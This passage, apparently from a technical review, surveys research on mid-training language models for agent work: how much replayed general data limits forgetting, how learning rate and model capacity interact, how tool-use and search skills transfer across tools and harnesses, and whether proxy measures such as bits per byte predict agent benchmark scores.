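Replaying substitute data can even make forgetting worse. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small fine-tuned Llama model on Verilog, a language for designing chips, and replayed text from another developer's corpus. With ordinary next-token training on that text, the model forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because the replayed text was also new to it. Forgetting nearly vanished when they instead penalised the model for changing its predictions on the same text. It also nearly vanished when they gave the model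 only the marker that opens a document and replayed the text it generated, which looked like pre-training text.

### How much replay? The critical mixture ratio

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, look for the largest share of specialist data that a model can be trained on without lasting damage to its general abilities. They pre-trained four models, from 460 million to 3.1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. They then trained each model for another 20 billion tokens on mixtures of that general data and financial text, with financial text making up an eighth or more.

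A share of financial text in the training mix is feasible if the loss on financial text falls, the loss on general text ends no more than a set tolerance above its starting value, and the general loss passes its peak before the run ends. The last condition means the model must be recovering from the stability gap when training ends. The critical mixture ratio is the largest feasible share.

To predict it, the researchers fit how the two losses change with the number of tokens T:

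change in domain loss = α₁·T^s₁ + β₁

change in general loss = α₂·T^s₂ + α₃·T^s₃ + β₂

The general loss needs two powers because it rises and then falls, a shape that the single power in the Hephaestus formula could not produce. For each share, the fitted curves give the point at which the general loss turns. If that point comes exactly at the end of the run, the share is critical. Doing this for several run lengths gives the final law, R = α₄·T^s₄ + β₃, where R is the critical share. At 20 billion tokens it predicts:

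| Parameters | Largest share of financial text | Replay needed |
|---|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| 940 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% | 52.2% |

Larger models tolerate more specialist data, and so do models trained for longer, because their general abilities have more time to recover. Models also tolerate more specialist data when it resembles the general corpus. For the smallest model, the critical share was 36.7% for academic papers, which already made up about a tenth of the general corpus, and 29.8% for finance data.

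The tolerance is a choice, like the weight on agent skill in a mixture law. Gu and colleagues set it at 0.05, which is generous. With the Chinchilla constants, a rise in loss of that size would set a model pre-trained on 200 billion tokens back to roughly where it stood at 92 billion. A stricter tolerance would give smaller shares of specialist data.

The law also holds for only one model size at a time, and the researchers leave prediction across sizes to future work. If the trend in the table continued, an 8-billion-parameter model could take about 57% specialist data. Stage I of Hephaestus, at 36% agent data, would be well below that limit, and the two stages together, at 56 to 68%, would be at or above it. This is a very rough guide, because Hephaestus used different data and Gu and colleagues measured only losses, not benchmark scores.

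### How much replay? The forgetting law

Bethune and colleagues reach a startlingly different figure, which is that 1% replay is enough. They pre-trained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then trained them further on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens available and replay shares from 0 to 5%. That made 1,500 runs. They measured each at the point where its loss on unseen specialist text was lowest, before overfitting set in. Their law for the loss on pre-training data afterwards is:

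L_old = L₀ + A·D^β/((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

Forgetting, measured as the rise in loss from its level before the new training, grows with the number of distinct specialist tokens and shrinks with the number of model parameters. Replay also reduces it. The fitted replay coefficient for GitHub code is 1,512, which means that a 1% replay share reduces forgetting as much as making the model 16 times larger.

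Using the published constants, the middle term for the 41-million-parameter model and 30 million tokens of code is about 0.57 without replay and 0.10 with 1% replay. For the largest model, it is 0.07 and 0.01. The benefit of replay varies a lot by subject. Replaying 1% reduces the term about 28-fold on a set of mathematics exercises unlike anything in the pre-training corpus, but only by half on Wikipedia.

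The law is accurate to within 0.5% on average. When fitted only to the smaller models and datasets, it predicted the loss for the larger ones to within 0.83%. That error, about 0.02 on a loss of 2.5, is small enough to tell no replay from 1% replay in a small model, but too large to tell 1% from 5% in a model with a billion parameters.

The 1% and 52% replay figures come from studies of very different amounts of new data. A third of Gu and colleagues' run is almost 7 billion tokens of financial text, over 200 times the most that Bethune and colleagues used. If we extrapolate the forgetting law that far beyond its data, with the constants for code, a billion-parameter model and 1% replay, its middle term rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which already exceeds Gu and colleagues' tolerance. Mid-training for agents involves tens or hundreds of billions of new tokens, so the 1% rule suits a company tuning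 a model on its internal documents much better than it suits NVIDIA.

The forgetting law also includes a term, E, that no amount of replay removes. It is about 0.05 for every subject. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pre-training usually ends at a learning rate near zero, which lets the model settle, and restarting at a higher rate undoes some of that settling even if all the data is old.

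### Learning rate and spare capacity

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA set replay at 20% of their blend, hoping to avoid any loss on general benchmarks. This nearly worked on the larger Nemotron model, whose averages for knowledge, mathematics, code and common sense were all within 1.2 points of their starting values after 65 billion tokens. Code fell the most, from 80.8 to 79.6, which is a little odd for a blend made mostly of code, though a difference that small may be chance. Raising replay to 40% gave no clear benefit.

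On the smaller model, they ran 100 billion tokens at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 79.4 | 64.3 | 79.7 |
| 0.00001 | 78.5 | 66.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.00003 | 76.7 | 61.5 | 74.3 |
| 0.00005 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 61.7 |

At the highest rate, the model solved about 90 fewer of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, despite the replay. Its scores on the knowledge tests fell by at most three points.

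The lowest rate gave smaller agent gains after SFT, but it protected general skills, so Singhal and colleagues used it for the larger model. They used the highest rate for the smaller model because it favoured agent skill. The smaller model's gains on SWE-bench therefore came with a setting that can seriously damage its mathematics. This damage was measured before SFT, and later training may repair some of it.

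The larger model's results may also have stayed stable for reasons other than replay. That model was four times the size of the smaller one and was trained at a fifth of the learning rate, and either difference could have protected it. Replay was tested only at 20% and above, so a developer can't tell whether 5% would have done as well.

Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Without replay, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but took proportionally more steps. When every batch included replayed English text, the models could learn Spanish quickly at a high learning rate without losing much English.

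The two findings may not conflict. Marek and colleagues measured loss on ordinary English. A competition problem needs a long chain of correct steps, and a model could get worse at producing one while its average loss on web text barely changes. Marek and colleagues also used models thousands of times smaller. Guo and colleagues found that the best learning rate varies with the model. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did best at 0.0003, a rate that made the 3-billion-parameter OpenLlama worse.

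Spare capacity also limits how much specialist data a model can learn without losing general abilities. Marek and colleagues compared a model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter with one pre-trained on 17,000. With replay, the lightly trained model learned Spanish and kept its English. The heavily trained model had no spare capacity and lost some English with every gain in Spanish, however strong the replay. For comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 10 trillion tokens gets 1,250 tokens per parameter. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models can take a bigger specialist share, since all four of their models were trained on the same 200 billion tokens and the smallest had the least spare capacity.

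A data mix that preserves general abilities in one run may not do so in another with a different learning rate, model size or pre-training history. For example, a developer who copies a recipe's 20% replay but doubles its learning rate may not get the same result.

### Averages that hide losses

Whether a model has forgotten anything also depends on where developers look. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, mid-trained seven base models of 3 to 24 billion parameters on about 27 billion tokens each, using general web pages, chat data and specialist data for mathematics, code and science. They report that general performance held up. For Granite 3.3, an IBM model with 8 billion parameters, the average of six general tests supports this:

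| Mixture | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 83.5 | 52.2 | 80.4 | 56.3 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | 78.7 | 46.0 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 66.5 |
| Mathematics and code | 78.1 | 47.4 | 74.7 | 73.5 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 78.1 | 47.0 | 74.9 | 74.2 | 66.5 |

The average stays level because it includes GSM8K, and the models were trained partly on mathematics. Without GSM8K, the full mixture lowers the average from 68.1 to 64.9. The researchers note the drops on individual tests and suggest that the web pages in every mixture limited the losses.

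The same six-test average fell in five of the seven models. It fell most in the largest model, Mistral Small, from 75.0 to 69.5. This counts somewhat against the idea that bigger models forget less, although Mistral Small also started with the highest score and so had the most room to fall.

Adding data from one specialist subject also mostly improved scores in the others. Adding code to the mathematics mixture raised Granite's mathematics average from 36.4 to 45.0, and adding science raised it again to 48.8 while code scores stayed level. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science, the model scored 22.6 before mid-training, 17.3 after mathematics alone and 29.1 with the full mixture. Random guessing would score 25 on average, so on their own these results are weak evidence that training on mathematics alone harms science ability.

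The evidence is better for models tested after RL. Runwal and colleagues gave Granite the same RL on mathematics and code after two different mid-training mixtures. The GPQA score reached 52.9 if mid-training had included science and 35.5 if it had not. Adding science to the RL data instead left the score almost unchanged at 35.7. The science sources held about 1.2 billion tokens, or 4% of the mid-training run if the model saw each token once. Leaving out a small share of the mixture can therefore greatly reduce later performance, which is a risk for developers who cut general data to make room for trajectories.

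Comparing the parameters helps explain this. The mixtures with and without science moved Granite's parameters almost equally far from the base model, but in different directions. The cosine similarity of the two changes was 0.52, where 1 would mean identical directions. With the other settings fixed, the mixture seems to determine the direction of the change but has little effect on its size.

One loss in these experiments came from the length of the training sequences rather than their subject matter. Runwal and colleagues trained on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, and Granite's score on a test of finding information in 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5, though its score at 8,000 tokens improved slightly. A short stage of training on long sequences brought the 128,000-token score back to 38. Averaging the parameters before this stage, with 15% from the base model and 85% from the mid-trained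 one, brought it to 42. The loss would badly hurt an agent's performance on long tasks, and replaying short documents would not prevent it. Runwal and colleagues left agent tasks to future work.

### Changing the mixture during the run

The stability gap suggests starting with a small share of specialist data and raising it later. The Data Mixing Agent learns when to change the share during continual pre-training, much as RegMix-D does for pre-training. It is a policy with 2.1 million parameters, not a language-model agent, and it chooses the next mixture based on the mixtures and scores so far.

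To train the policy, Yang and colleagues drew up 384 random schedules, each a sequence of mixtures, and trained a small proxy model from scratch on each. After every change of mixture, they measured the model's loss on samples of two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems. The policy learned from these records which changes tended to help, using a form of RL that discourages overrating untried mixtures. During a real run, it uses the large model's losses on the same two benchmarks to pick the next mixture.

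They compared it with a fixed ratio chosen by RegMix, on models with 3 billion parameters that differed in their pre-training corpus. Each cell gives the average on general tests, then the average on the target subject:

| Target, and pre-training corpus | Before | Target data only | RegMix | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, DCLM | 52.8 / 8.9 | 41.4 / 32.8 | 51.4 / 29.3 | 54.0 / 33.0 |
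| Mathematics, FineWeb-Edu | 52.4 / 8.2 | 41.5 / 32.5 | 50.9 / 29.6 | 52.1 / 32.2 |
| Mathematics, Nemotron-CC | 52.8 / 9.1 | 40.7 / 32.1 | 52.5 / 27.3 | 53.7 / 30.0 |
| Code, DCLM | 52.8 / 11.4 | 42.0 / 32.6 | 49.5 / 26.4 | 50.9 / 28.1 |

The policy beat the fixed ratio on both averages in all four comparisons, by 1.2 to 2.7 points on general tests and 1.7 to 3.7 on the target. In the first row, it matched training on mathematics alone without any loss of general ability. That is the best case, because the policy's own training data also came from DCLM. Code was a harder test because the policy had trained only on schedules for mathematics. It still beat RegMix on code, but lost two points of general ability and scored well below training on code alone.

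Changing the mixture during training does not guarantee a better result. Dynamic batch loading, an older method that gives more weight to whichever domain is furthest behind its expected loss, scored 50.7 and 29.2 in the first comparison, slightly worse than the fixed ratio. The learned policy favours general data early, raises the share of mathematics quickly in the middle, and brings general data back at the end, settling near RegMix's fixed ratio. Hephaestus also went from a balanced stage to a specialist one, but its training ended without a return to general data.

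The average share of mathematics was close to what the critical mixture ratio would suggest. The first run stopped at 19.9 billion tokens, when its 10 billion tokens of mathematics ran out, so mathematics made up about half. Gu and colleagues' limit for a model of that size and a run of that length was 47.8%, but they worked with financial text, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The compute savings are less impressive than the scores. In the mathematics runs, the policy used about 106 fewer GPU hours than RegMix on average, but producing the 384 schedules took 1,996, so it would take about 19 such runs to recover those hours. Yang and colleagues warn that the policy may do worse when the target data is very unlike the original corpus. Trajectories full of tool responses are a good example. A version for agents would also need a benchmark loss for tool use to guide it.

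## Do the gains carry over to new tools and tasks?

A developer who has preserved a model's general ability also wants its agent skill to work outside the training data, on new tools, tasks and harnesses. An agent trained on weather and calendar tools may have to use an unfamiliar hotel-booking tool. One trained to repair software may have to research a question on the web. An agent may also have to do a familiar job in a harness with different instructions, tool names and call format.

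You can't always tell from an average score which of these a model has learned. Hephaestus, for example, improved in only two of six AgentBench environments, and its training data included trajectories from one of them. The largest gains so far are in transfer across harnesses. There are also gains on unfamiliar tools, but they come from a few areas, and agents seem to need search data to search the web well.

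### A corpus for general tool use

Jiang and colleagues built the MidTool corpus to teach general tool use rather than coding or search specifically. Just over half of it is filtered web pages, PDFs and code. The code comes mostly from folders of documentation, examples and tutorials.

An open Qwen model wrote most of the rest as questions, answers and trajectories based on those documents. For instance, it used a guide to setting up a private network server to write a question about which setting sends all traffic through the server, then a trajectory in which an agent installs the software. These "context-grounded" examples give a model practice at using messy documentation to work out what a tool does and which arguments it needs.

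The remaining 9% of the tokens are "native" trajectories. OpenAI's GPT-5 models generated many of them from the definitions of real tools, and the rest are recorded runs and filtered traces from an NVIDIA dataset. They give the model practice at making tool calls, including when the user leaves out a necessary detail.

The researchers mid-trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on this corpus. They gave every model the same SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples and also trained some with 64 steps of RL in 526 simulated environments. They tested the models on BFCL-v3, MCP-Universe and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The τ²-Bench column in the table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

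| Training | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, SFT | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| 4B, SFT and RL | 39.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| 4B, mid-training and SFT | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
| 4B, mid-training, SFT and RL | 54.2 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| 8B, SFT | 47.6 | 10.4 | 15.2 |
| 8B, SFT and RL | 45.8 | 17.6 | 15.7 |
| 8B, mid-training and SFT | 51.1 | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| 8B, mid-training, SFT and RL | 55.1 | 21.3 | 25.2 |

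Mid-training raised scores on all three benchmarks at both model sizes, with and without RL. It also made RL more useful on unfamiliar tools. On MCP-Universe, RL added about one point without mid-training, and 5.1 and 7.3 points with it. Reward during RL was a poor guide to transfer, since the models without mid-training eventually earned nearly the same rewards in the simulated environments but still scored lower on all three benchmarks.

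### Where the gains came from

The MCP-Universe pass rates fit a test of 179 tasks, which would mean the 4-billion-parameter model solved 3 tasks after SFT alone, 9 with mid-training and 18 with mid-training and RL. Fifteen of those 18 were financial analysis tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 6 tasks to 7 with mid-training and SFT, and reached 17 only after RL. No mid-trained model solved any of the tasks that combine several tool servers. The scores in the table look smoother than these counts because they give partial credit.

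τ²-Bench is similarly uneven. Most of the gain came from the shop, where mid-training and SFT took the smaller model from 9.4% to 20.8% of tasks. On telecoms tasks, both models got slightly worse unless RL followed, and the larger one stayed worse even then. On the part of BFCL-v3 that checks whether a model avoids calling tools that don't fit the request, mid-training cost 3.5 points at the smaller size and 5.2 at the larger, before RL.

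Every model still scored zero on web search, including the released versions of Qwen3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general tool-use data does not teach long, exploratory searching, and that this needs its own data. They may well be right, but a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether mid-training helped a little.

It is also uncertain how unfamiliar the tools were. The corpus contains 2.6 million different tool names. The researchers kept known benchmark repositories out of the code and searched the finished corpus for text that overlapped with the tests. They found fewer than 20 suspicious passages, all harmless on inspection. But the search finds only shared wording, and they acknowledge that it could miss tool definitions that closely resemble those in MCP-Universe.

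In a small pilot, the team mid-trained a multimodal Gemma model on the same text-only corpus and tested it on tasks further from the training data, which required image tools. The share of tool calls that ran successfully rose from 59% to 72%, but the model's answers barely improved, with the overall score rising from 0.057 to 0.066 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Why native trajectories alone did not transfer

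For their ablation, Jiang and colleagues fixed the 4-billion-parameter model and its SFT, and changed the mid-training data:

| Mid-training data | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| General-purpose corpus, 20 billion tokens | 43.1 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Filtered web pages, PDFs and code | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| The same plus native trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
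| The same plus context-grounded examples | 44.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Complete MidTool corpus | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Native trajectories without the context-grounded examples improved results on BFCL-v3, worsened them on MCP-Universe and halved the τ²-Bench score. The τ²-Bench drop is probably not chance. With four attempts per task, the model solved 36 of the 278 customer-service tasks at least once, compared with 57 without mid-training and 78 with the complete corpus. Only the complete corpus improved all eight measures reported across the three benchmarks.

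Their explanation is that the two kinds of example complement each other, with one teaching precise calls and the other teaching the model to read unfamiliar documentation. The MCP-Universe results fit this explanation closely. Adding either kind alone to the filtered corpus lowered the score by about four or five points, while adding both raised it by 6.5. Some of that interaction may be noise, since few tasks were solved and each row is a single run.

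The ablation also changes the length of the run and the share of native trajectories. If each run went through its data once, as the training settings indicate, the run with native trajectories but no context-grounded examples lasted 12.6 billion tokens, 14% of them from native trajectories. The complete run lasted 20.3 billion tokens, 9% of them from native trajectories. The weak transfer could come from the missing context-grounded examples, the larger share of native trajectories or the shorter run. Jiang and colleagues leave a comparison at equal budgets to future work, so their result can't be used to choose a ratio.

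### Continual pre-training for search agents

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* covers the data that MidTool lacked. It describes AgentFounder, a search agent from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. The team continued pre-training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model for about 200 billion tokens, then for another 100 billion with longer sequences.

Running real searches for that much data would have cost too much, so the team generated the agent data without calling any tools. It collected facts from the web on each subject and had a model write difficult questions that combine several of them. For each question, the model then wrote a plan and only the first tool call. In a check of this data, a filter raised the share of sound examples from 50% to 82%. The team also reused old trajectories, including failed ones. It added several alternative actions at each step, so the training text shows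 a choice among options followed by the real tool response.

To test whether the gain depended on later training, the team fine-tuned two versions of the model, one with continual pre-training and one without, on three different datasets. Among the benchmarks, BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, GAIA covers general research tasks, and HLE consists of expert-level questions.

| SFT data | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | HLE |
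|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 26.9 → 31.4 | 29.8 → 35.6 | 67.0 → 72.8 | 23.5 → 30.4 |
| Set B | 28.6 → 39.9 | 35.6 → 43.3 | 71.8 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 31.5 |
| Set C | 24.5 → 38.8 | 36.7 → 44.3 | 68.9 → 71.8 | 27.9 → 28.9 |

All twelve scores rose, by about six points on average for each set. The gain on any one benchmark depended heavily on the SFT data, ranging from 4.5 to 14.3 points on English BrowseComp. The average score with three attempts rose from 54.2% to 62.2% over 315 billion tokens, and 3.8 of those 8 points came in the first 15 billion.

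It is less clear whether training on search data helps with other tool use. AgentFounder scored 70.0 on ACEBench, a general tool-use test, compared with 67.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size. But the models were also fine-tuned differently, so continual pre-training may not explain the gap. In the other direction, from software to search, NVIDIA's larger Nemotron model gained three points on BrowseComp from a mid-training blend made mostly of software data. However, about 3% of the trajectories in an early snapshot of that blend came from searching and browsing.

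### Search and code trajectories at a fixed share

Peng and colleagues directly compared different kinds of trajectories. Each mid-training run on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 30 billion tokens of background data and 10 billion derived from trajectories, so the trajectory share was always 25%. Every model received the same SFT. FinSearchComp tests financial research, and SkillsBench tests varied tasks that come with written instructions.

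| Trajectory data | FinSearchComp | SkillsBench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 35.1 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Search | 40.1 | 9.7 | 50.3 | 31.4 |
| Code | 39.5 | 8.8 | 52.4 | 34.4 |
| Both | 40.9 | 9.3 | 53.6 | 35.9 |
| Both, tool responses masked | 42.2 | 6.5 | 53.2 | 33.9 |
| Restructured | 43.5 | 11.1 | 54.4 | 36.4 |

As expected, search trajectories did better on SkillsBench and code trajectories did better on the two software tests. But the choice mattered surprisingly little. Mid-training with search trajectories improved SWE-bench Verified by 8.1 points, and mid-training with code trajectories improved financial research by 4.4 points.

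This looks like transfer between quite different tasks, but the background data could explain much of it, since it contained 9.4 billion tokens of code and no run used it alone. The safest comparison is between the rows with mid-training, where changing the kind of trajectory changed the software scores by two or three points.

The masked row bears on the dispute over tool responses because Peng and colleagues computed the loss there only on the agent's own turns. Those turns made up 22.5% of the tokens in their code trajectories and 9.8% in their search trajectories. Masking helped on financial research and hurt on the other three tests. The team didn't see the ten-point drop that NVIDIA got from leaving tool responses unmasked, perhaps because trajectories were only a quarter of the run and they had cleaned the tool responses.

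For the last row, the team turned trajectories into long reading exercises. Some ask the model to reproduce one passage from among several similar ones, some to combine facts from several documents, and some to work out what a file contained after a particular edit. Training on these exercises gave higher scores than training on the raw trajectories on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. The exercises also include worked solutions by a DeepSeek model, which the raw trajectories lack, so the improvement may come partly from the extra reasoning as well as from the new arrangement.

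Adding any one of the three kinds of exercise improved on SFT alone on all 12 agent benchmarks tested, but mixing them gave less consistent gains. The mixture scored highest on software repair, but slightly below SFT alone on BrowseComp and no higher than SFT alone on SealQA, a test of fact-finding among conflicting search results. A model trained on only the file-tracking exercises scored 31.4 on SealQA, seven points above the mixture. The total was fixed at ten billion tokens, so the mixture contained only three or four billion of each kind.

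### From one harness to another

Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA tested the smaller Nemotron model in six harnesses after 100 billion tokens of mid-training and full SFT. The table gives its SWE-bench Verified score in each harness and, in the last column, that harness's share of the trajectories in an early snapshot of the training data.

| Harness | No mid-training | Blend without trajectories | Full blend | Share of trajectories |
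|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 59.7 | 60.5 | 63.5 | 14.0% |
| Codex | 42.1 | 45.9 | 61.1 | 19.4% |
| Claude Code | 46.0 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 1.3% |
| OpenCode | 52.0 | 50.1 | 63.1 | 5.2% |
| Pi | 45.7 | 48.8 | 59.9 | Not listed |
| Hermes | 43.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | Not listed |
| Average | 48.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 | – |

The full blend raised the average score across harnesses by 11.6 points, compared with 3.8 points in OpenHands, the harness NVIDIA used for its main SWE-bench results. Trajectories account for most of this difference. They added 9.9 points on average but 3.0 in OpenHands, so a developer who compared mixtures only in OpenHands would greatly underestimate the benefit of trajectories. Before mid-training, the best and worst harnesses were 17.6 points apart. Afterwards, every harness except Hermes was within 3.6 points of the best.

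The larger Nemotron model shows the same pattern. After 65 billion tokens of mid-training and the shorter SFT, it gained 0.6 points on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, but 8.6 on average in the other five harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 6.8 points on average across those five.

How much of this is transfer depends on which harnesses the model had already seen. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode all appear in the training trajectories. Pi and Hermes do not appear by name, yet the model gained 14.2 points in Pi and 6.7 in Hermes. That is encouraging, but the model may still have seen them, because about 15% of the trajectories carry only a generic or unknown label and the SFT data also came from several harnesses. Singhal and colleagues note that they never trained on trajectories from only one harness, so they can't separate the benefit of varied harnesses from the benefit of having trajectories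 at all.

They mixed harnesses because the Qwen3-Coder-Next team had found that trajectories from one harness transfer poorly to others. *DCAS* (2026), however, found that fine-tuning on trajectories with explicit planning, all from one harness, also helped in harnesses the model had never seen. The paper compared this model with one that had no such fine-tuning, so practice on successful runs could account for part of the gain.

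Other evidence suggests that adding more harnesses to training is not enough to ensure transfer. In *Harness-S* (2026), RL on a fixed mix of harnesses transferred less well to Claude Code and OpenClaw than a method that trains on failures that other harnesses can repair. That method still scored lower in both than in its original harness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding 1.3 billion tokens of trajectories from several harnesses to SFT, with each harness's planning aids and reminders left in. The models' developers say this improved generalisation in internal tests, but they give no scores.

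*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of familiar harness parts from a harness that someone else built independently. A developer whose model will run in customers' own software needs to test it on an independently built harness.

### Does variety matter as much as the share?

NVIDIA and the MidTool team both use varied agent data, on the theory that variety matters at least as much as quantity. Most direct tests of this come from fine-tuning and RL. In *ToolVerse* (2026), increasing the number of RL environments from 100 to 422 raised the BFCL-v3 score from 35.0% to 37.5%, and increasing it from 200 to 300 raised the τ²-Bench score from 27.6% to 32.1%. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns because performance improved more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and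 the second only 10. In both papers, more environments probably also meant more distinct tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

*DIVE* (2026) compares two fine-tuning sets of 48,000 trajectories each, one covering 373 tools and the other 2, and links the greater variety to better results on unfamiliar tools.

However, *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) found that agents coped better with changes to a tool's interface when they had learned a few tools from many examples. With many tools and little data on each, they tended to pick up superficial shortcuts. MidTool has about three calls for every tool name, so a model may need the documentation surrounding its native trajectories to learn what those names mean, which would fit the ablation.

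Transfer depends on the kind of action a model practises as well as the number of tools. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice at writing documentation for a repository transferred better to repository repair than practice at writing stand-alone scripts. Removing file edits from the training trajectories sharply lowered the repair score. Longer trajectories helped even when the amount of data stayed the same.

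For mid-training, the best evidence on variety comes from runs with a fixed budget, and it is mixed. In Peng and colleagues' runs, which all had a 25% trajectory share, the choice of trajectory data changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 4.1 points, about as much as NVIDIA gained in OpenHands by going from no trajectories to 10%. But when the AgentFounder team replaced part of its planning data with reworked trajectories, keeping the total near 50 billion tokens, its score on the English version of BrowseComp did not change. Its score on the Chinese version rose by 3.1 points, and its GAIA score fell by 2.9 points, or three questions.

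What goes into the agent share can clearly matter, but the evidence doesn't show that variety matters as much as the size of the share, because nobody has varied both in one experiment. A useful test would need only four mid-training runs, with trajectories from either one harness or ten making up either 10% or 30% of the mixture. It would then evaluate all four models in a harness absent from their training data.

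## Can cheap measurements stand in for agent performance?

Someone who asks an agent to fix a wrong invoice total cares whether the total comes out right. Most experiments that choose data mixtures measure loss, because the small base models in them could not finish such a task under any mixture. A developer who relies on those experiments is assuming a whole chain of predictions:

| From | To | How the link can fail |
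|---|---|---|
| Loss of a small model | Loss of a large model | The best mixture shifts with model size and repetition |
| Loss of a base model | Its accuracy on tasks | The average hides the tokens that matter, and the relation changes with the training data |
| Scores of a base model | Agent scores after SFT | SFT teaches some of the missing skills anyway |
| Agent scores after SFT | Agent scores after RL | Heavy SFT can leave RL less to improve |
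| Scores in the developer's harness | Success in the user's harness | The same model can score very differently in another harness |

The middle three links are the ones that cheap measurements are supposed to cover.

### From loss to accuracy

Researchers usually predict accuracy in two steps, as Meta did for Llama 3. They predict benchmark loss from the training budget, then accuracy from that loss. Yangyi Chen and colleagues used this method in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs* (2025). *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes fitting accuracy directly to the training budget instead.

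Loss does not reliably predict accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed existing data and found that a straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend.

Loss can be a poor guide to agent performance partly because it averages over tokens of very unequal importance. Suppose a correct tool call is 20 tokens long. Model A gives 19 of them a probability of 99% and the token for the date a probability of 10%. Model B gives every token 88%. The average loss is about 0.125 for both. But if each model always writes its most probable token, B gets the call right and A probably gets the date wrong. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also identifies averaging as a problem, and replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that takes in token-level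 losses and earlier accuracy scores. The network's average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for an S-shaped curve.

Small differences in per-step accuracy also become large differences in task completion. If an agent has to get 27 steps right and each succeeds 97% of the time, it finishes 44% of its tasks. At 99% per step, it finishes 76%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the true relation is less steep, but it is still far from linear.

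The worst problem with using a proxy to choose a mixture is that the link between the proxy and performance depends on the mixture. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) reports that a model's loss on one dataset predicts its loss on another along a smooth curve, and that the training data determine which curve. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares checkpoints trained on two different data distributions and finds that the same amount of computing led to different accuracy. A developer who fits the curve on one mixture can't safely use it to judge another, and fitting a new curve for every mixture would cancel much of the proxy's savings. As a remedy, *Capability Salience Vector* proposes weighting the loss on each token by how much that token matters for a given skill.

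### Bits per byte

Loss per token is also hard to compare between models because different models split text into tokens differently. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss over a text, measured in bits (base-2 logarithms), by the text's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. For example, a loss of 0.69 per token, measured with natural logarithms, is about one bit per token, so if a token averages four bytes, the model scores about 0.25 bits per byte.

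IQuest Research (2026), in *IQuest-Q1*, tracked a 320-billion-parameter model through pre-training and mid-training, 29 trillion tokens in total, by computing its bits per byte on held-out agent trajectories. A low value means that the model assigns high probability to a competent agent's actions. The model doesn't have to generate anything, so repeating the measurement at every checkpoint takes little compute. The team combined it with tests of single abilities, which helped them choose data. Their description of the method includes no figure for how well either measure predicted the finished model's agent scores.

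Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, did test the prediction. At NVIDIA, they collected ten public base models whose developers had also released a post-trained version. They took successful runs by frontier models on software tasks, replayed them, and ran each task's tests on the intermediate states of the code to find the first edit that made the tests pass. They call this the decisive step. Each base model then received everything that came before that step, and the researchers measured three things:

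- the bits per byte that the model assigned to the recorded edit, leaving out the formatting around tool calls;
- how often it picked that edit from a list with three others that failed the tests;
- how often at least one of 32 continuations that the model wrote itself passed the tests.

They used a rank correlation to compare the resulting rankings with the post-trained models' ranking on SWE-bench Verified. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

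| Measurement on the base model | Rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified after post-training |
|---|---|
| Bits per byte on the decisive edit | 0.964 |
| At least one of 32 continuations passes | 0.951 |
| Bits per byte on every step | 0.915 |
| Picking the edit that works | 0.867 |
| RepoBench (completing a line using other files) | 0.830 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 0.091 |
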